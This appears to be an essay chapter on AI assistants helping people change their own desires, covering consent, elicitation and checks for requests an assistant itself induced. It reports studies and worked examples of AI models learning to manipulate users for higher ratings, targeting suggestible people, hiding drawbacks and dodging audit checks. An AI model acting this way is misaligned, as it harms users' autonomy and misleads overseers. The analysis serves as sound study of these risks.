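Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 Android users for seven days, asked them to rate their regret from one to seven after social media sessions, and analysed 1,445 sessions. Regret was about twice as strongly linked to overrunning the intended time (β = 0.76) as to the length of the session (β = 0.36). When the researchers put both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. were also linked to more regret (β = 0.304), even after allowing for their length.

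So the scroller may regret twenty minutes she didn't plan but not an hour she did. But people reported the overrun and the regret in the same survey, so someone who felt bad about a session might misremember having intended a shorter one. About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, so the assistant shouldn't conclude much from one bad morning.

None of these studies asked people whether they wanted to have different desires, so they are only indirect evidence about reflective preferences. They also measure different things, so an assistant should expect the results to conflict. Suppose the scroller says at lunch that she wants to stop at eleven, but every night she plans to watch for another two hours, and she regrets nothing the next day. Her request may express what she thinks she ought to want. If she plans to watch for twenty minutes, watches for two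 hours and regrets it nearly every time, her request seems much more likely to reflect what she wants.

In both cases, the assistant should show her the pattern and ask what she makes of it. Ashton and Franklin propose something similar for recommender systems, which could tell users what they seem to like, give examples from their history, and let them correct any mistakes.

### How asking can change the answer

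Several of the apple-orchard participants told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. That's good if the aim is to help people reach a considered view, but bad if the aim is to learn what they thought before. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". One of their examples is a framing result from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical.

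An assistant could easily do the same to the scroller by accident. If she gets up at half past six, "you lose two and a half hours every night" and "you still get five and a half hours' sleep" describe the same night, but they tend to prompt different answers.

The wording of a question can influence people's answers, but only to a degree. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that researchers have to work hard to find large, systematic framing effects, and that some effects shrink as people gain experience. The scroller has plenty of experience of being tired, so wording may affect his answers less. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when the original preferences were weak or uncertain. If the same holds for answering questions, an AI needs to be especially careful when questioning someone who half wonders whether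 he ought to drink less.

A neutral question such as "What would you like your evenings to be like?" is better than a leading one such as "Are you ready to take back your nights?" Yes-or-no questions are risky because people tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives this tendency as a reason why asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can lead them to say it did. Koralus adds that people choose differently on average when rejecting an option than when accepting one, and that the order of the options can matter even when the wording is balanced. The assistant could therefore ask which evenings she would keep as they are, and on another day ask which she would change.

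The assistant can also give arguments on both sides. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a prompt that could be adapted for this. It instructs a language model to imagine a large and varied group of people choosing between two options, and to list the same number of reasons for each choice. The assistant could give three reasons why someone might keep scrolling late and three why someone might stop, then ask the person which apply. But the reasons may not be equally good, and listing the same number for each side can misrepresent the facts. An assistant shouldn't try to come up with three health benefits of smoking, although it can fairly list what smokers enjoy about it.

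A second interview a few days later helps catch answers that came from a mood or the wording of the questions. The assistant should hold it at a different time of day, reverse the order of the questions, and get fresh answers before showing her the old ones. An answer she gives on both Thursday afternoon and Monday night is less likely to be a passing thought.

But a second interview can't undo a lasting effect of the first. If the first conversation changed her mind, she will repeat her new opinion in the second, and it will look stable. So the assistant should save her opening request word for word before it asks anything. Koralus would have AI systems ask open-ended questions that leave people in charge of their own judgments, and to stay in charge, people need to be able to see what they first asked for.

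### Agreeing to the method

The scroller can agree completely with the goal and still hate how the assistant pursues it. If the assistant only asks "Is it all right if I help?", it won't learn which ways of changing her preferences she would accept. The assistant should name each method, explain how it expects the method to affect her, and let her accept or refuse each one separately. Ashton and Franklin compare this kind of consent to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it.

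The scroller's answers will be hard to guess. Choi and colleagues interviewed 11 heavy computer users before building their assistant and found that they strongly preferred notices to locks. Most wanted a gentle tone, but some thought bluntness could sometimes work better. In the later trial, nine of the 22 participants complained about interruptions. About half worried about privacy because the software took a screenshot every two seconds, and one of them switched it off when dealing with payments. So the scroller has to agree to what the assistant may look at as well as what it may do.

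She is happy to get facts about sleep and a reminder at a quarter past eleven. She refuses anything that plays on her guilt about her son. Such pressure might well work, which is a good reason to let her rule it out beforehand. She also refuses hidden steering, such as the assistant making its replies duller late at night so that she puts the phone down.

### Can someone agree to covert influence?

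Another person might say, "Do whatever works, and don't tell me." The request makes sense, since he may expect a trick to stop working if he knows about it. Whether his agreement is valid depends partly on what makes an influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence in *Online Manipulation* (2019). In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) defends the emphasis on hiddenness on the grounds that once a person notices an influence, it becomes part of their own decision-making, and they can weigh it like any other consideration.

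The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar don't think manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin agree, arguing that people can be manipulated by something they are aware of and understand. Habits are good evidence for this view, because noticing an influence gives someone the chance to resist it but not necessarily the ability. Some of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed knew while scrolling that they had gone past their limit, and they carried on.

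Hiddenness is also hard to define. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) asks what has to be hidden from the person. If not mentioning that a text came from an AI is enough, then every unlabelled AI text is manipulative, which seems far too broad. Yet a definition that requires hiddenness also misses important cases of manipulation.

Covertness matters for consent even if critics are right that it doesn't define manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them, and concludes that nobody can consent to covert influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) says only that covertness makes it difficult to consent or resist.

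The milder view is closer to the truth, because covertness comes in degrees and people can agree to some kinds of ignorance. A patient in a drug trial agrees not to know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo, but she knows which drug is being tested, what it is for and how to leave the trial. Similarly, the scroller could let the assistant choose when to turn her screen grey late at night. She would know the aim, the method and the limits, but not the exact time. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as done without the target's permission, and here the assistant would have her permission.

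"Whatever works" is too vague to count as permission. The person doesn't know which methods he is agreeing to, and he can't object to a method if he can't tell when the assistant is using it. A method he doesn't notice could also change the wish he started with. Ashton and Franklin worry that a recommender required to respect people's meta-preferences might change those too, and then change their tastes with apparent permission. An assistant free to use any method could make someone content with five hours' sleep, and he would report that the plan had worked very well.

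An assistant can keep the timing secret if the person asks it to, but it should refuse to hide its aim or its methods. It should also keep a record that the person can read afterwards. If Benn and Lazar are right, a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is announced in advance, so telling someone about a method isn't enough to make it acceptable.

### A short written agreement

In her first interview, on Thursday 8 October, the scroller says she wants to stop scrolling at eleven every night. In her second, the following Monday, she admits that eleven was what she thought a sensible person would say, and that late weekends don't bother her. The assistant writes down what she settles on.

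| | Agreement of 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Stop me scrolling at night." |
| Goal | On work nights, she watches what she planned to watch and puts the phone down by 11.30. She isn't trying to enjoy the videos less. |
| Reasons | She is tired at work and short-tempered at home, and has wanted this for about a year. |
| What she wants to keep | Some time at the end of the day when nobody needs her. |
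| Allowed methods | A question at 10.30 about her plans for the evening. Reminders at 11.15 and 11.30. A grey screen at some point after 11.30. Facts about sleep when she asks. A question each morning about how the night compared with the plan. |
| Forbidden methods | Guilt or shame. Any mention of her son. Reading her screen or messages. Deliberately dull replies. Anything that isn't on the allowed list. |
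| Exit rule | She can skip a night or end the plan at any time without giving a reason. The assistant may ask once which of the two she means. |
| Review date | 9 November 2026. The agreement ends then unless she renews it. |

She decides how many videos the goal allows because, in the regret study, overrunning a plan mattered more than the length of the session. The morning question asks for a comparison and doesn't mention regret, so it doesn't suggest that she should feel any.

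The dates matter because AI models can keep using a preference after the person has changed it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well models track preferences that change over a long conversation history. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct answer 28.5% of the time and chose an earlier preference 29.5% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did better, at 63.5% and 19.5%. Giving Astra a much shorter history that only implied the change didn't help. It then chose the earlier preference 38% of the time. If the scroller decides in November that midnight is fine, the assistant should replace the old goal in the agreement and date the new one, instead of relying on a remark in the chat.

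## Checking that the assistant did not create the request

The scroller's agreement records what she wants and roughly how long she has wanted it, but not where the wish came from. If a second-order desire gives an assistant a reason to help change a first-order one, an assistant that can induce the second-order desire can create that reason itself.

Ashton and Franklin have this worry about recommender systems, but they don't know how easily a system could change someone's meta-preferences. They say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so changing them should be harder. A nearby fast-food restaurant, for example, can change what someone wants to eat right now without changing her wish to be healthy. But an assistant that talks to someone every day for a year has far more chances to influence her than a restaurant does.

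A request counts as manufactured only if the assistant or its operator caused the wish by means the person would reject. If the person would have had the wish anyway, the assistant's methods may still be bad, but they didn't produce the request. If the person doesn't object to the methods, the assistant has influenced them in the way friends and doctors often do.

Suppose a man named Owen uses an assistant for recipes and train times. He spends most Friday evenings alone with a film and enjoys them. One Friday he asks what to watch, and the assistant adds that people who keep choosing to be alone are often avoiding something. The remark irritates him, and then he can't stop thinking about it. Two weeks later he writes, "Help me stop wanting to be on my own so much." He means it, and a man who has been lonely for years could have sent the same message.

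### Does the history of a wish matter?

On Frankfurt's theory, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how their desires fit together now. If Owen sides wholeheartedly with his wish to be more sociable, the wish is his. Critics raise the manipulation objection. Someone who can implant a desire could also implant approval of it and contentment with that approval, so the victim would pass every test Frankfurt sets.

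The best-known example of this objection comes from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours as fully as Ann does. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

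John Christman's test also looks at how a desire developed, but it depends on whether the person herself would have resisted that development. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she acquired it. To answer properly, Owen would need to know why the assistant made its remark.

An engineer could partly answer Mele's question by examining how the influence worked. Only Owen can answer Christman's, and the assistant may have altered the judgment he would use to answer it. He may well say, "I'm glad it told me, I needed to hear it." What he said beforehand, such as a list of forbidden methods like the scroller's, is better evidence of what he would reject. But hardly anyone writes such a list before making an everyday request like asking for a film recommendation.

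Frankfurt never accepted the objection. In a 2002 reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, he argued that even if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would still be responsible for what they did with it, since nobody controls the circumstances that shape them.

Someone can agree with Frankfurt about this and still want to check where requests come from. He was asking whether a person is responsible for his actions, while an assistant has to decide whether it can treat a request as permission. Suppose a plumber damages a boiler and the householder later calls him to repair it. She does want it repaired, and somebody should repair it, but the plumber can't use her call as proof that he behaved well.

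### A model in which the AI can change the person who judges it

The usual mathematical model of an AI system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

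Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person scores what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
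- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person. The AI's action a_t can therefore change both.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that the person gives a step when in cognitive state θ.

The person's earlier and later selves can now score the same step differently, so the system's designer has to choose whose score counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, two of which bear most directly on manufactured requests. H is the horizon, the number of steps that count, and each sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1.

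- Real-time reward is Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). The person scores each step as she is at that step.
- Final reward is Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). The person scores every step, including the early ones, as she is at the end.

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is more like final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what they want.

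The main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he rates being shown them at 100.

Under real-time reward, a system that influences Bob loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later step, a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the figures are 100 and 30, so influence earns more once the horizon reaches three steps, which is long enough to make up for the first-step loss. Under final reward, Bob the believer also scores the step that converted him, so there is no first-step loss and influence earns more even with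 a horizon of one.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward, for finite cases with two reward functions, no randomness, and a change in the person that can't be undone. If some policy can achieve a higher long-run average score after the change than any policy can without influence, then every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait, for instance, attracts clicks immediately and erodes users' trust in the platform only later, so a shorter horizon strengthens the incentive to use it.

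Carroll and colleagues then attach the same numbers to a much nicer story. Diana is tired and doomscrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she wants it to nudge her in future. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, although Carroll and colleagues admit that the nudge could be paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the numbers can't treat them differently. Distinguishing them would require further facts, such as how the AI changed the person and whether the person had agreed to it.

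The DR-MDP has no direct way to record that agreement. A person in the model scores individual steps, and can object to a change only by giving a low score to the action that causes it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let people score the change from one reward function to another, which would allow the model to represent preferences about preference change.

### Why it pays to give Owen a problem

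Suppose Owen rates every session and the company trains the assistant to maximise the total. He gives plain answers about films and trains a 5 each. The remark about avoidance annoys him, so he gives that session a 2. He then comes back for coaching, which feels personal and important, and gives each of those sessions an 8. Over H sessions, the ratings for plain answers total 5H, and the ratings for the remark followed by coaching total 2 + 8(H − 1), or 8H − 6.

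| Sessions | Plain answers | Remark, then coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 74 |

Inducing the wish raises the assistant's score from the third session on, and by then Owen is sincerely asking for help. Owen gives these scores in real time. If the company instead asked him to rate all his sessions at the end, he might give the remark an 8 as well, because it "opened his eyes", and the remark would then raise the assistant's score from the first session.

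The table assumes that the remark always works. Suppose instead that it works with probability p, and that otherwise Owen ignores it and goes back to plain answers at 5 a session. Inducing the wish then gives a higher expected total once p(H − 1) is greater than 1. If one user in ten is open to the suggestion, making it to everybody gives a higher expected total from the twelfth session. If one in fifty is, it takes until the fifty-second. Many people won't stay that long, but if the assistant can tell which users are suggestible, it can make the remark only to them and come out ahead from the third session, as in the table.

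### What researchers have found

This kind of targeting has appeared in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. Some users' background details implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the rest.

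In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. This is closer to Owen's case, because these users didn't already have a strong wish. But Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, since the simulated user always enjoyed the harmful act and then gave the chatbot a higher rating. The simulated conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so they couldn't reveal a strategy that takes several sessions to work. The study is nearly two years old and involved no real users, so it is evidence that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not of how common this is in today's assistants.

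*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real users. Researchers from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential harm: distorting a user's beliefs about reality, their value judgments, and their actions. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

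Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People who ask for help changing what they want are mostly talking about their lives, so the higher figure is more relevant to them.

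The category closest to manufactured requests is distorted value judgments. Typically, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or told someone what they deserved, without helping them work out what they valued. But users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?". Owen's assistant made its remark unprompted, so the study does not directly estimate how often that happens.

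Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, including people who had sent messages the AI had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgments. Some may still have occurred, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. It would miss people whose values shifted without their noticing, and it would count Owen, who is grateful for the remark, as a case without distortion. Users who do regret such a shift may never go back to tell the chatbot.

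The finding also applies only to the December sample. Sharma and colleagues separately studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They must have found some with signs of actual value distortion, because they report an approval rate for those conversations. That rate was well below average, as one would expect if the signs include regret.

Conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. So did conversations where users had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this would reward its assistant for some of the conversations that harm people most. The comparison is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. There is also some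 evidence against the most pessimistic reading. The team tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people prefer, using 360 invented prompts designed to get an assistant to take over someone's judgment. Selecting the answers the model scored highest barely changed how often this happened.

An assistant also has to be persuasive for this to work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to prepare. In the last experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the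 average gift to Save the Children by about 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were bad at spotting false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem for Christman's test, because people can't object to a falsehood they didn't notice.

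The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and they measured opinions about policy and gifts to charity. Nobody measured whether an AI can make people want to have different desires. Owen may care much more about his Fridays than most people care about a policy, which would make him harder to persuade. Or he may never have thought about them and have no arguments ready, which would make him easier to persuade.

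### Asking who raised the matter and when the wish began

The simplest check is to look through past conversations to see who mentioned the subject first. This works in Owen's case because the log contains the assistant's remark and nothing earlier from him about being alone too much. The record needs to go back to the first mention, because an assistant that saved only Owen's opening request would miss the remark it made two weeks earlier.

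A more careful assistant, or one under stronger training pressure, could pass this check easily. It could recommend films about lonely men who find friends, ask Owen every Monday who he had seen at the weekend, and wait for him to raise the subject. The log would then show that he raised it himself. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who asked "am I wrong?" also raised the matter first, but the assistant's answer could still shape what they went on to want.

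Good conduct can also fail this check. A doctor who notices that a patient's eyes are yellow and asks how much he drinks has raised the subject first, and she would be negligent not to. If someone tells an assistant that his chest hurts whenever he smokes, the assistant should say something. So if the assistant raised the subject first, that is a reason to check whether what it said was true and relevant.

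An assistant can also ask whether the person had the wish before they started using it. If the scroller deleted the app last winter and reinstalled it within a week, that is good evidence that her wish came first. Past attempts are better evidence than memories, because people reinterpret their past to fit what they now believe. Once Owen believes that he avoids people, he may remember doing so throughout his childhood. The assistant shouldn't ask him for written proof, but it can ask what he has already tried, which is useful to know anyway.

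Even when someone had a wish before using the assistant, the assistant may be the main reason the wish is now strong. Owen may have wondered once or twice, years ago, whether he should get out more, and the assistant may have turned that passing thought into a project. Checking whether the wish came first will also become less useful as people start using assistants younger. Someone who has talked to one since the age of twelve will have formed few of their adult wishes before using it.

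### Waiting, and asking somebody else

If the assistant persuaded Owen in a single conversation, the effect may wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on new donation decisions was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. So waiting should remove much of the effect of one-off persuasion.

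Waiting only helps if the assistant avoids the subject. The participants in the study had one or a few conversations with strangers, whereas Owen uses his assistant most days, and a weekly "How are you getting on with seeing people?" would sustain the wish. Waiting also can't undo what someone has already done. The donors had already given their money by the time their decisions returned to normal.

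Genuine wishes fade too, so if a smoker's resolve to quit has weakened by March, that doesn't show it was fake. Waiting would harm her, since every month of delay is another month of smoking. An assistant should help her at once and, if it needs to, look into the wish's history while she is quitting. When a change would be hard to reverse and nobody needs it urgently, such as cooling towards a brother, waiting a few weeks does little harm.

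Asking another person can reveal things that waiting can't. If Owen's sister says, "But you love your Fridays," she is reminding him of something the assistant never knew or never mentioned. She may also have her own reasons for wanting him to go out more, or less. The family of a gay man who wants to be straight might be the worst people he could ask. Anyone Owen asks also hears the story from him, and he may tell it in the assistant's words. A friend who hears "I've realised I'm avoidant" will respond to that description rather than to the fact that Owen likes films.

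Owen could ask a different company's chatbot instead, which is better than nothing if he gives it the original exchange rather than his own summary. But if both companies train on users' approval, both assistants may have the same bias. Some of the people who most need another opinion have nobody to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of conversations with at least moderate signs of dependence on the AI involved people whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

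### Asking who gains

If the company sells a coaching subscription, it can make money from Owen's new problem. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the assistant created his request, because people who sell real help profit from it too. A stop-smoking clinic makes money from smokers who want to quit, and that doesn't make their wish to quit any less genuine.

The opposite mistake, assuming that an assistant has no incentive to create requests if nobody profits from them, is easier to make. A charity could run Owen's assistant with no subscription and nothing to sell, and still train it on users' ratings. The table of his sessions would look the same. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the model learned to manipulate even though nobody stood to profit. An evaluator should therefore ask what the training rewards as well as who gets paid. One way is to check whether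 the assistant's score goes up when a user acquires a problem. If it does, the developer can stop counting sessions that grew out of the assistant's unprompted suggestions toward the score.

Users can't see any of this, and Owen couldn't learn even from a perfect log of his conversations whether he would have had the wish without the assistant. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences a person if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Nobody can observe Owen's year both with and without the assistant, but a developer can make a similar comparison across many users. Among users who consent to a trial, it could stop the assistant from making unprompted remarks about habits to a randomly chosen group, then compare how many in each group later ask for help to change.

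Suppose 5% of users ask for help when the assistant makes no such remarks and 7% ask when it does, because the remarks sway a suggestible 2%. With 10,000 people in each group, that is 500 requests against 700, far too large a gap to be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is 50 against 70, which chance could plausibly explain, so a small trial might miss targeting of the kind Williams and colleagues found. A clear gap would show that the remarks cause requests, but someone would still have to read the remarks to judge whether the assistant manufactured those requests, since the extra 2% might be people with chest pains whom it was right to warn.

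### Don't all wishes come from somewhere?

A natural objection is that these checks set a standard no wish could meet. Brown's lawyer began wishing to paint when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in law. Her wish would do badly on the checks because the colleague raised the subject, the wish didn't exist before, and it might have faded if she'd had a busy month. Yet it seems to be the truest wish she has. Brown cites psychological work suggesting that people construct some preferences only when asked about them. If an assistant may never cause a wish, it can't help anyone the way the colleague helped the lawyer.

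An outside cause alone doesn't make a request manufactured. The definition also requires means that the person would reject, and the lawyer has no reason to reject a question. She knew who was asking, she could have said "yes, always", and she worked out the answer herself. In Mele's terms, the question engaged her judgment, whereas the dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth's. Brown's other example is a mother who asks her proud son, a would-be oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. She may well hope to change his mind, but she does it by giving him something true to think about.

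The case changes if the colleague wants the lawyer's job, so he asks her every evening when she is exhausted, praises her sketches more than they deserve, and never mentions what painters earn. Her wish to paint might feel the same to her, but now it looks a lot like Owen's. If she found out and was furious, she would have good reason to think again. But she might still want to paint, because she has spent three months painting and loved it. Although her wish began as his scheme, she would now have reasons for it that he didn't give her, and a manufactured request can become a person's own in this way.

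Some cases remain unclear. The colleague could want the lawyer's job but ask her only one question, once, that happened to be very good. His motive would be bad but his method would be the same as the kind colleague's, and people will disagree about whether she has a complaint. Cases like this are probably ordinary for assistants, because a remark that a developer's training favoured for keeping people talking may also be true and worth hearing. Brown thinks recommendations are most useful when people understand why they are getting them. Owen is worse off than the lawyer in this respect, because she can make a fair guess at why a colleague would ask about her career, while he has no idea why a film recommendation came with a diagnosis.

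### What to tell the person

When the assistant finds from the record that it may have prompted the request, it should tell the person before helping. It could write to Owen, "I was the one who suggested this two weeks ago. Before that, you'd told me you enjoyed your Fridays, and I had no evidence that you were avoiding anything." It should show him the original exchange and then leave the subject alone. If he comes back unprompted in a month and still wants to spend more time with people, the assistant can help him and should note in the agreement how the wish began.

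The assistant shouldn't refuse him permanently. He may have been lonely all along, and he would then lose its help with a real problem because it had made a clumsy remark. It also shouldn't tell him that his wish isn't really his, since it doesn't know that and he might believe it.

The assistant shouldn't be the only one to do these checks. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private space to reason before answering, the reasoning was heavily distorted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. An assistant whose training had rewarded remarks like the one to Owen might conclude on reflection that he had needed to hear it. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on common tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation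 in others.

Owen should therefore be able to search his own history for the first mention of a subject, and an outside evaluator should be able to examine the unprompted remarks of many assistants to many users. Both tasks need records going back months, and those records will contain some of the most private things people type. The company could instead record only the date and wording of each unprompted suggestion about the user's habits, and whether the user had mentioned the subject before. Owen could read that in a minute and delete it if he liked.

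## Helping someone quit a habit or resist an impulse

Once an assistant has good reason to think a wish is the person's own, it still has to choose how to help. It can try to weaken the craving, as the smoker hopes, or help put the temptation out of reach, which is closer to what the scroller asked for. Cravings usually take a long time to weaken. Putting the temptation out of reach works faster, but the benefit may end as soon as it is back within reach.

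### Weakening a temptation or removing it

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model in 2001 that puts numbers on this choice. Each option has a considered value u, meaning how good the person thinks it is on reflection, and a temptation value v, meaning how strongly it pulls at her in the moment. A menu is the set of options in front of her, and its value to her is:

max(u + v) − max(v)

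Each maximum is taken over all the options on the menu. She picks the option with the highest u + v, so her judgment and her craving both influence the choice. The formula then subtracts her craving for the most tempting option, whether or not she takes it.

Suppose a woman is trying to eat better. Let u be how much she values a food apart from temptation, and v be how tempting it is. For her, a salad has u = 6 and v = 1, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 4. If a restaurant serves both, she orders the salad because its total of u + v is 7 and the burger's is 6. The menu's value to her is the total for the food she orders minus the highest v on the menu, or 7 − 4 = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 7 − 1 = 6. She orders a salad in both cases, so her receipts wouldn't show the difference, but the burger makes the first menu worth 3 points less because resisting it takes effort.

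She can recover those 3 points by going somewhere that doesn't sell burgers, or by coming to want burgers less. If the burger's v drops to 1, the menu with both dishes is worth 7 − 1 = 6, the same as salad alone. But if the craving starts out stronger, weakening it a little may not help.

| Burger's temptation value (v) | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Burger | 2 |
| 6 | Burger | 2 |
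| 4 | Salad | 3 |
| 3 | Salad | 4 |
| 1 | Salad | 6 |
| Burger not on the menu | Salad | 6 |

Lowering the craving, v, from 8 to 6 gains her nothing, since she still orders the burger. She benefits only when v falls below 5 and she orders the salad instead. Taking the burger off the menu gives her the full benefit of 6 at once, however much she craves it. So when a craving is very strong, it makes sense to remove the option first and work on the craving afterwards. Real cravings vary from day to day, though, so a drop from 8 to 6 would probably still lead her to order the salad on a few evenings.

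The formula leaves out the drawbacks and limits of removing a temptation. The scroller also uses her phone as an alarm clock, and the smoker can empty her drawer but can still buy cigarettes at the corner shop. The formula also keeps v the same however often the woman resists, whereas many cravings fade when people stop giving in to them. Finally, it assumes that the considered value is the one that counts, an assumption Watson and Frankfurt argued about.

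In the model, the woman would give up to 3 points to have someone take the burger off the menu before she arrives. This explains why people use commitment devices, which are ways of restricting or penalising their own later choices.

### How a chatbot interviews a smoker

Many smokers are ambivalent about quitting. Counsellors often help them with motivational interviewing, which involves asking for the person's own reasons to change and reflecting them back instead of arguing for the change. A smoker who hears a lecture on lung cancer tends to defend smoking, but if someone asks what bothers her about it, she makes the case for quitting herself.

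*The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes MIBot, a chatbot from Toronto that turns this method into a fixed sequence. MIBot introduces itself, asks permission to talk about smoking, and then goes through five to seven rounds. In each round, it asks a scripted open question, the smoker answers, a language model writes a short reflection on the answer, and MIBot asks whether the reflection made sense.

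MIBot first asks the smoker what she likes most about smoking. Suppose she says she likes getting out of the office for ten minutes. A simple reflection would repeat this in other words, while a more complex one would add a guess, such as that a cigarette is the only break nobody questions. If the guess is right, she has learned that her plan for quitting will need to replace that break. MIBot then asks what else she likes, what she dislikes, what she would like to change, what life would look like after the change, and how she would get there. Because the sequence is fixed, MIBot moves on even if she says a reflection made no sense, whereas a current assistant could ask what it had got wrong.

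In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, this conversation mainly affects u. The smoker may understand better afterward why she wants to quit, but she will crave a cigarette just as much that evening.

MIBot is designed to guide smokers towards deciding to quit, and its questions favour that outcome. It never asks whether they would rather keep smoking. Participants in the study knew its aim because the recruitment notice described a chatbot designed to promote readiness to quit. An assistant that slipped the same questions into a chat about films would treat a contented smoker much as Owen's assistant treated Owen.

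Zhu and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how important quitting was to them, how confident they were and how ready they felt. People gave these ratings before the conversation, straight after it and a week later. The study didn't measure whether they quit. The importance rating is closer to a measure of endorsement than anything in the abstinence trials, although the conversation itself could raise it.

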